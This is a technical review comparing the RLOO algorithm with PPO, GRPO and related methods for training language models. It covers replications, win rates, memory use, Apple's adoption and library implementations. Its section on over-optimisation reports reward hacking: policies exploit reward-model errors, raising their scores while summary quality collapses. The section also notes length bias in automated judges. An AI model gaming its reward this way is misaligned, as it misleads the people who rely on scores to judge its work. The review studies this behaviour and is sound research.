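Within weeks, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published a better PPO implementation in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They set out to reproduce OpenAI's early work on TL;DR and documented more than 20 details that affect the result. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each and a single learning rate. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. They used λ = 0.95 and started the value network from the reward model, so neither choice prevents PPO from working well on short summaries.

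This suggests that 67.6 was a weak result for PPO, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may judge differently. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes another critic-free algorithm, allows a better comparison because it used GPT-4 and human reference summaries on the same dataset. Its 2.8-billion-parameter PPO model won 67.4 per cent of comparisons, about the same as the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model of Ahmadian and colleagues. The smaller size was a handicap, since PPO at 1.4 billion parameters won only 51.7 per cent. The two sets of results are otherwise reasonably comparable. For DPO at 6.9 billion parameters, *REBEL* reports 68.4 per cent and Ahmadian and colleagues report 66.6.

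The amount of training also differed. Huang and colleagues trained PPO on a million sampled summaries. Ahmadian and colleagues ran 600 steps of 512 prompts, which gives PPO about 307,000 summaries and RLOO with k = 4 about 1.2 million. *REBEL* quotes win rates of 77.6 per cent for Huang and colleagues' PPO model and 77.9 per cent for RLOO with k = 4. So the two methods reached nearly the same win rate when trained on roughly equal numbers of summaries, though the judges differed.

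In June 2024 Hugging Face tested RLOO with the same supervised and reward models that Huang and colleagues had used for PPO, which removed two of the differences between the earlier experiments. With k = 2 and GPT-4 as judge, the 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO model won 78.7 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries. That is 4.5 points above the original result for k = 2 and slightly above the one for k = 4. A 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 21.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 40.1 per cent after RLOO. Hugging Face says RLOO performs "competitively to PPO", a more modest claim than the original paper's.

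The replication gives good evidence that RLOO's score on TL;DR is reproducible, even in an implementation where rounding errors caused clipping to discard a large share of the data. It was not fully independent, though, because Ahmadian supplied part of the code. RLOO's ten-point lead over PPO on this task did not hold up.

### Memory and speed

RLOO would still be the better choice at equal quality if it needed less memory and time, and the measurements of these are clearer than those of quality. Hugging Face found that RLOO used 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size. It ran twice as fast with the 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

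RLOO drops only one of PPO's four models, the value network, but saves more than a quarter of the memory because training that network also takes memory to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. PPO trains two models and runs two frozen ones, which takes 36 bytes per parameter, while RLOO trains one and runs two frozen ones, which takes 20. The saving is 44 per cent, close to the 46 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for ReMax. The rest of Hugging Face's saving presumably comes from the memory needed to process text and from details of the implementation.

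How much time and memory RLOO saves over PPO depends on k, the number of answers it draws per prompt. *REBEL* measured time and peak memory at 2.8 billion parameters for batches of 512 prompts. Its own algorithm, which draws two answers per prompt, used about as much of both as RLOO with k = 2. PPO and RLOO with k = 4 were both slower and needed more memory. With the number of prompts fixed, RLOO generates twice as many answers with k = 4 as with k = 2, which accounts for much of the difference between the two settings. Since k = 2 did nearly as well on average in the original experiments, it looks like the better choice for short answers.

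### Over-optimisation and automated judges

Ahmadian and colleagues did not study reward over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so that its score rises while the quality of its answers falls. Their model selection makes this more of a concern, because for each method they evaluated the checkpoint with the highest test reward, measured by the same reward model used in training. GPT-4's judgments provide a check on the final win rates, but the researchers reported only reward for the experiments on λ and clipping.

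Huang and colleagues show that reward can be a misleading measure of summary quality. Two of their four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs drifted very far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs had a higher total reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

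Automated judges have their own weaknesses. In the first version of the paper, Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well their simulated win rates agree with human evaluations. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate increased with summary length. Rescaling the rewards in each batch, an optional step in PPO, produced shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate vanished when they compared summaries of similar length. An implementation detail that changes how much the model writes can therefore shift the win rate by a few points.

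### A larger benchmark and later comparisons

In the broadest retest, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) compared some seventeen algorithms on TL;DR and HH in more than 3,500 training runs, citing *Back to Basics* as their inspiration. They started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and gave every algorithm the same tuning budget of three settings, with three values of each. They then used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the trained models' answers with those of the supervised model on 200 prompts.

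| Method | TL;DR, win rate (%) | HH, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on HH. With 200 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, so these gaps are probably real, but the gap between GRPO and REINFORCE on TL;DR could be chance. Best-of-N cloning, which like RAFT imitates the best of several samples, did about as well on summaries but much worse on dialogue. DPO did as well as REINFORCE, but this was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so the result doesn't contradict RLOO's lead over ordinary DPO.

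Spangher and colleagues did not test RLOO. The most similar method in their benchmark was GRPO, whose best settings used 10 or 20 answers per prompt, compared with two or four in the original RLOO experiments. They estimate that their judge was right only about 70 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were random, they would pull every win rate towards 50 per cent and hide some of the true differences. Systematic mistakes, such as a bias towards longer answers, could create false ones.

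The benchmark also leaves the main doubt about PPO unresolved, because Spangher and colleagues did not vary λ, the setting that probably spoiled PPO in the original experiments. They varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature for both PPO and REINFORCE, but not the clipping range. Equal tuning budgets favour the algorithm with fewer settings to get right. That is a fair test for a developer with limited time, and it supports the practical case for REINFORCE, but it is weaker evidence of which algorithm is better when both are well tuned.

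Two papers from 2026 compare PPO with GRPO and find almost no difference in performance. *AgentArk* trained models with a reward for individual reasoning steps. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points, and it needed more compute. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 250 steps and reports scores of 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO. Neither experiment concerns human preferences or includes RLOO, but both are consistent with the summarisation retests, in which a working PPO and a method without a critic performed about equally well.

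## How RLOO was adopted and how it relates to GRPO

Apple provides the clearest documented case of a company using RLOO to train models for its products. For the first Apple Intelligence models, in 2024, it combined the leave-one-out advantage with mirror descent instead of the plain REINFORCE loss. Mirror descent limits each update by penalising the new policy for moving away from the previous one. Apple found this combination more effective than PPO and called the leave-one-out estimate crucial for stable training.

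A year later, in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple wrote that it had "continued to use" RLOO as its "main RLHF algorithm", citing Ahmadian and colleagues. Since the 2024 method was a hybrid, Apple seems to apply the name to any method with a leave-one-out advantage. Apple gives no formula for the 2025 loss, so the limit on updates may have remained.

Apple used RLOO in training both of its main 2025 models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on users' devices and a larger one that runs on servers. It scored answers to general prompts, with or without images, using a reward model trained on human preferences. For mathematics and for science questions about images, it used a rule to check the final answer instead. Ahmadian and colleagues had tested RLOO only with learned reward models.

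Apple also generated answers and trained on them at the same time. One set of machines generated and scored answers and put them in a buffer, while another trained the policy from the buffer and periodically sent back new weights. This system performed about as well as an earlier one that alternated between the two jobs, and it used 37.5 per cent fewer devices and 75 per cent less compute time. Answers in such a buffer can come from a slightly outdated policy, a condition that hurt RLOO in the experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues. Apple's result suggests that some delay does little harm, though Apple doesn't state how old the answers were.

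Human graders judged Apple's model, whereas the research comparisons of RLOO and PPO lacked human grading. In Apple's multilingual evaluation, the model after RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 it lost to the model after supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the RLHF stage worked in a large commercial project, but it does not show that RLOO worked better than another algorithm would have, because Apple compared the model only with the version before RLHF.

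Apple announced a third generation of models in 2026, developed with Google, and described their training as supervised fine-tuning combined with "multi-stage reinforcement learning". Apple did not name the algorithm in the announcement but promised a technical report. In late October, Simon (2026) noted in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had not published a model card for the larger of its two on-device models. It is therefore unclear whether Apple still uses RLOO.

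### The RLOO trainer in TRL

Hugging Face added an RLOO trainer to its TRL library in June 2024 and rewrote it in version 0.22.0 to align it with the library's GRPO trainer. According to the current documentation, Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the new version is more general. It accepts any function that returns a number for each answer, whereas the 2024 version expected a reward model. The documentation's opening example trains a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a function that checks the final answer.

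The rewrite can also save memory, because TRL does not load the reference model if a developer sets the KL coefficient β to zero. If a program also grades the outputs, the policy is the only language model in the training loop, compared with four in standard PPO.

By default, TRL draws two answers per prompt, sets β to 0.05 and uses each answer for a single update. The loss is then plain REINFORCE, as in the original paper. But if a developer reuses a batch for further updates, TRL uses PPO's clipped loss, with one ratio for the whole answer and a default ε of 0.2. This is much stricter than PPO, which clips each token's ratio separately. For an answer of 256 tokens, TRL's default maximum, the ratio reaches its upper limit of 1.2 when the probability of each token has risen by an average of about 0.07 per cent, whereas PPO allows each token's probability to rise by 20 per cent. So two developers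 who both report using TRL's RLOO may have trained with different losses, and one of them may have used the clipping that Ahmadian and colleagues deliberately removed.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which rescales the whole-answer ratio to avoid this problem. For an answer of T tokens, GSPO takes the T-th root of the ratio and clips the result. With the upper limit of 1.0004 that the paper quotes, a 256-token answer can become about 1.1 times as likely before clipping, and a 5,000-token answer about 7.4 times. In TRL's RLOO, the limit stays at 1.2 regardless of length.

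### How GRPO differs from RLOO

The Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, the same month as *Back to Basics*, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It became widely known the following year through DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Like RLOO, GRPO samples a group of k answers to each prompt and uses their rewards in place of a value network. With R̄ for the group's mean reward and σ for the standard deviation of its rewards, the two advantages are

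RLOO: Âᵢ = (k/(k − 1)) (Rᵢ − R̄)

GRPO: Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

RLOO and GRPO both scale Rᵢ − R̄, a response's reward minus the mean reward for its prompt. RLOO multiplies this difference by a constant, so a change in the learning rate can offset it. GRPO divides the difference by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which varies from prompt to prompt, so changing the learning rate can't undo the scaling.

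Consider a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with k = 4 and no KL penalty.

| Correct answers out of 4 | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In each row, the ratio between the figures for a correct and a wrong answer is the same under both methods, but GRPO's figures are 1.5 times RLOO's when two answers are correct and 1.73 times when one or three are. Compared with RLOO, GRPO therefore gives about 15 per cent more weight to prompts the policy usually gets wrong or usually gets right than to those it gets right half the time. The gap widens with larger groups. With 16 answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up the figures for a prompt with one correct answer about twice as much as for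 a prompt with eight.

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the groups are very large, RLOO's average update follows ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. GRPO's average update follows ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). The divisor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so GRPO gives a gain in success rate about five times as much weight at p = 0.01 or 0.99 as at p = 0.5. GRPO therefore does not maximise the average reward over prompts. Petrenko and colleagues describe the resulting bias as small and credit the point to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues.

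The formula gives extra weight to hard prompts, which may be welcome, but it gives the same extra weight to prompts the policy has almost mastered. Dividing by σ does have a practical justification. Rewards may vary more widely for some prompts than for others, and without the division, the prompts with a wide range dominate the update.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards looks riskier with a learned reward model, whose scores can be close together. At k = 2, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap between the two rewards, whereas RLOO makes smaller updates for near-ties. A right-or-wrong grader produces no near-ties, so the division does less harm there. Any harm from amplifying near-ties did not stop GRPO from doing best on summaries in the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues, which used larger groups.

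### Clipping, length and the KL penalty

GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped loss, with a separate ratio for each token. The clipping and the ratios matter only when the policy learns from answers from an earlier version of itself.

Petrenko and colleagues studied how this reuse affects entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it often rewards answers that were already likely, and repeated updates on the same answers speed up the decline. Pure RLOO trains only on fresh answers, so in most settings it retains more entropy than methods based on PPO's loss. It can still lose a lot of entropy when the starting model already prefers the answers that score well. In their experiments, runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher test accuracy.

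They also found that the rounding errors Hugging Face had encountered are systematic: rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits makes the computed ratio too high on average. Tokens with a positive advantage then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens with a negative advantage reach the lower limit too late. This hurts unlikely but good tokens the most and makes entropy fall faster. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision when computing the ratio fixes the problem.

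The clipped loss, as Petrenko and colleagues write it, also averages over an answer's tokens, while RLOO sums over them. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, averaging gives each token in the longer answer a tenth of the weight of each token in the shorter one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Under RLOO, every token in both answers has the same weight.

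RLOO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty at different points. RLOO subtracts it from the reward before comparing the answers, so an answer that differs more from the reference model than the others do loses some of its advantage. Hugging Face notes that no gradient passes through this penalty. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term with its own gradient. Because GRPO divides the reward by σ but doesn't scale the penalty, the penalty's relative influence varies by prompt. It is smaller when the rewards are close together, since dividing by a small σ magnifies the differences between them.

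### LOOP and other hybrids

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipped loss to train agents that act over many steps. LOOP has no value network and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. It clips per token, as PPO and GRPO do, so developers can reuse a batch for several updates.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used LOOP to train an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the reward for each attempt was the share of the task's automated tests that it passed. McClendon trained small add-on matrices rather than all the weights, using six GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which is modest hardware for a model of this size. Limited computing power ruled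 out reusing the attempts, so McClendon made only one update on each batch. Without reuse, LOOP's clipping has no effect, and the method is the same as RLOO apart from averaging over tokens. About ten rounds of training raised the share of tasks completed from 6.6 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent.

### Training on answers the policy did not write

A more radical change is to stop sampling from the policy. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the leave-one-out advantage to existing programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. Each group contained four solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect, and rewards ranged from +1 for passing all tests to −1 for failing to compile. This let them train without generating or testing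 new code, the slowest parts of the usual process.

Using answers from other sources gives up RLOO's guarantee that the gradient is correct on average. The method then only makes the better solutions in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. It still increased the share of test problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt.

| Training | Introductory (%) | Interview level (%) | Competition level (%) |
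|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| RLOO | 7.0 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| REINFORCE with GRPO's advantage | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning did better than RLOO on the two easier levels and worse on the hardest. GRPO's advantage estimate did better than RLOO's at every level, but Wu and colleagues did not systematically tune learning rates or batch sizes, so this is weak evidence that dividing by σ is better in general.

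With a half-billion-parameter model, RLOO solved only 0.12 per cent of interview-level problems, compared with 1.87 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Replacing each GRPO advantage with its exponential raised the figure to 2.15 per cent. The paper suggests that small models need rewards on a different scale. But the gain may come from the exponential making every weight positive. The model then imitates all the solutions, the good ones more strongly, and never learns to avoid the bad ones.

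Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, extended the approach to six code models and chose RLOO as the simplest algorithm available. They computed leave-one-out advantages and divided them by their standard deviation within each group. The division cancels the factor k/(k − 1), which multiplies both the advantages and their standard deviation. What they call RLOO is therefore REINFORCE with GRPO's advantage, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. TRL's RLOO trainer also has an optional normalisation, but it uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, so it leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged.

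Each training run took at most six and a half hours on a single GPU, yet scores on a set of simple Python problems rose by 48 per cent for the smallest model and 15 per cent for one 7-billion-parameter model. With longer training, the models' performance collapsed. The smallest model peaked after four passes through the data and solved none of the problems by the seventh.

Anand and colleagues traced the collapse to the log-probabilities, whose variance was below 1 in stable runs but reached several thousand in some failed ones. This probably happened because the loss for a wrong answer keeps falling as its log-probability goes towards minus infinity, so each update on that answer lowers its probability further. In ordinary RLOO, the policy soon stops writing the answer, so these updates end, but a fixed dataset repeats it on every pass. PPO's clipping, which Ahmadian and colleagues found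 unnecessary, might have helped here because it would stop the updates once the answer had become somewhat less likely.

### How common each method is

Training without a value network has spread well beyond RLOO under its own name. GRPO, LOOP and GSPO all do without one. Not all of the credit belongs to *Back to Basics*, since ReMax had dropped the value network in 2023 and DeepSeek's paper on GRPO appeared in February 2024, slightly before *Back to Basics*.

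The adoption of RLOO under its own name is harder to measure. Petrenko and colleagues call it "one of the most popular" ways to estimate the advantage for language models, but most of them work at Apple. The work they cite also includes LOOP, so they are counting uses of the estimator rather than the complete algorithm. The code-generation papers list RLOO beside PPO and GRPO as an established option. None of these sources reports how many users or models have adopted it.

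GRPO seems to be the more common starting point. Hugging Face rebuilt its RLOO trainer to resemble the GRPO one, and the 2026 papers that compared PPO with a critic-free method chose GRPO as that method. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a variant of GRPO to train both the standard and reasoning versions of Mellum 2. The developers chose not to use RLHF. A program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they did not need a reward model, and they feared that a reward model's errors would swamp the training signal.
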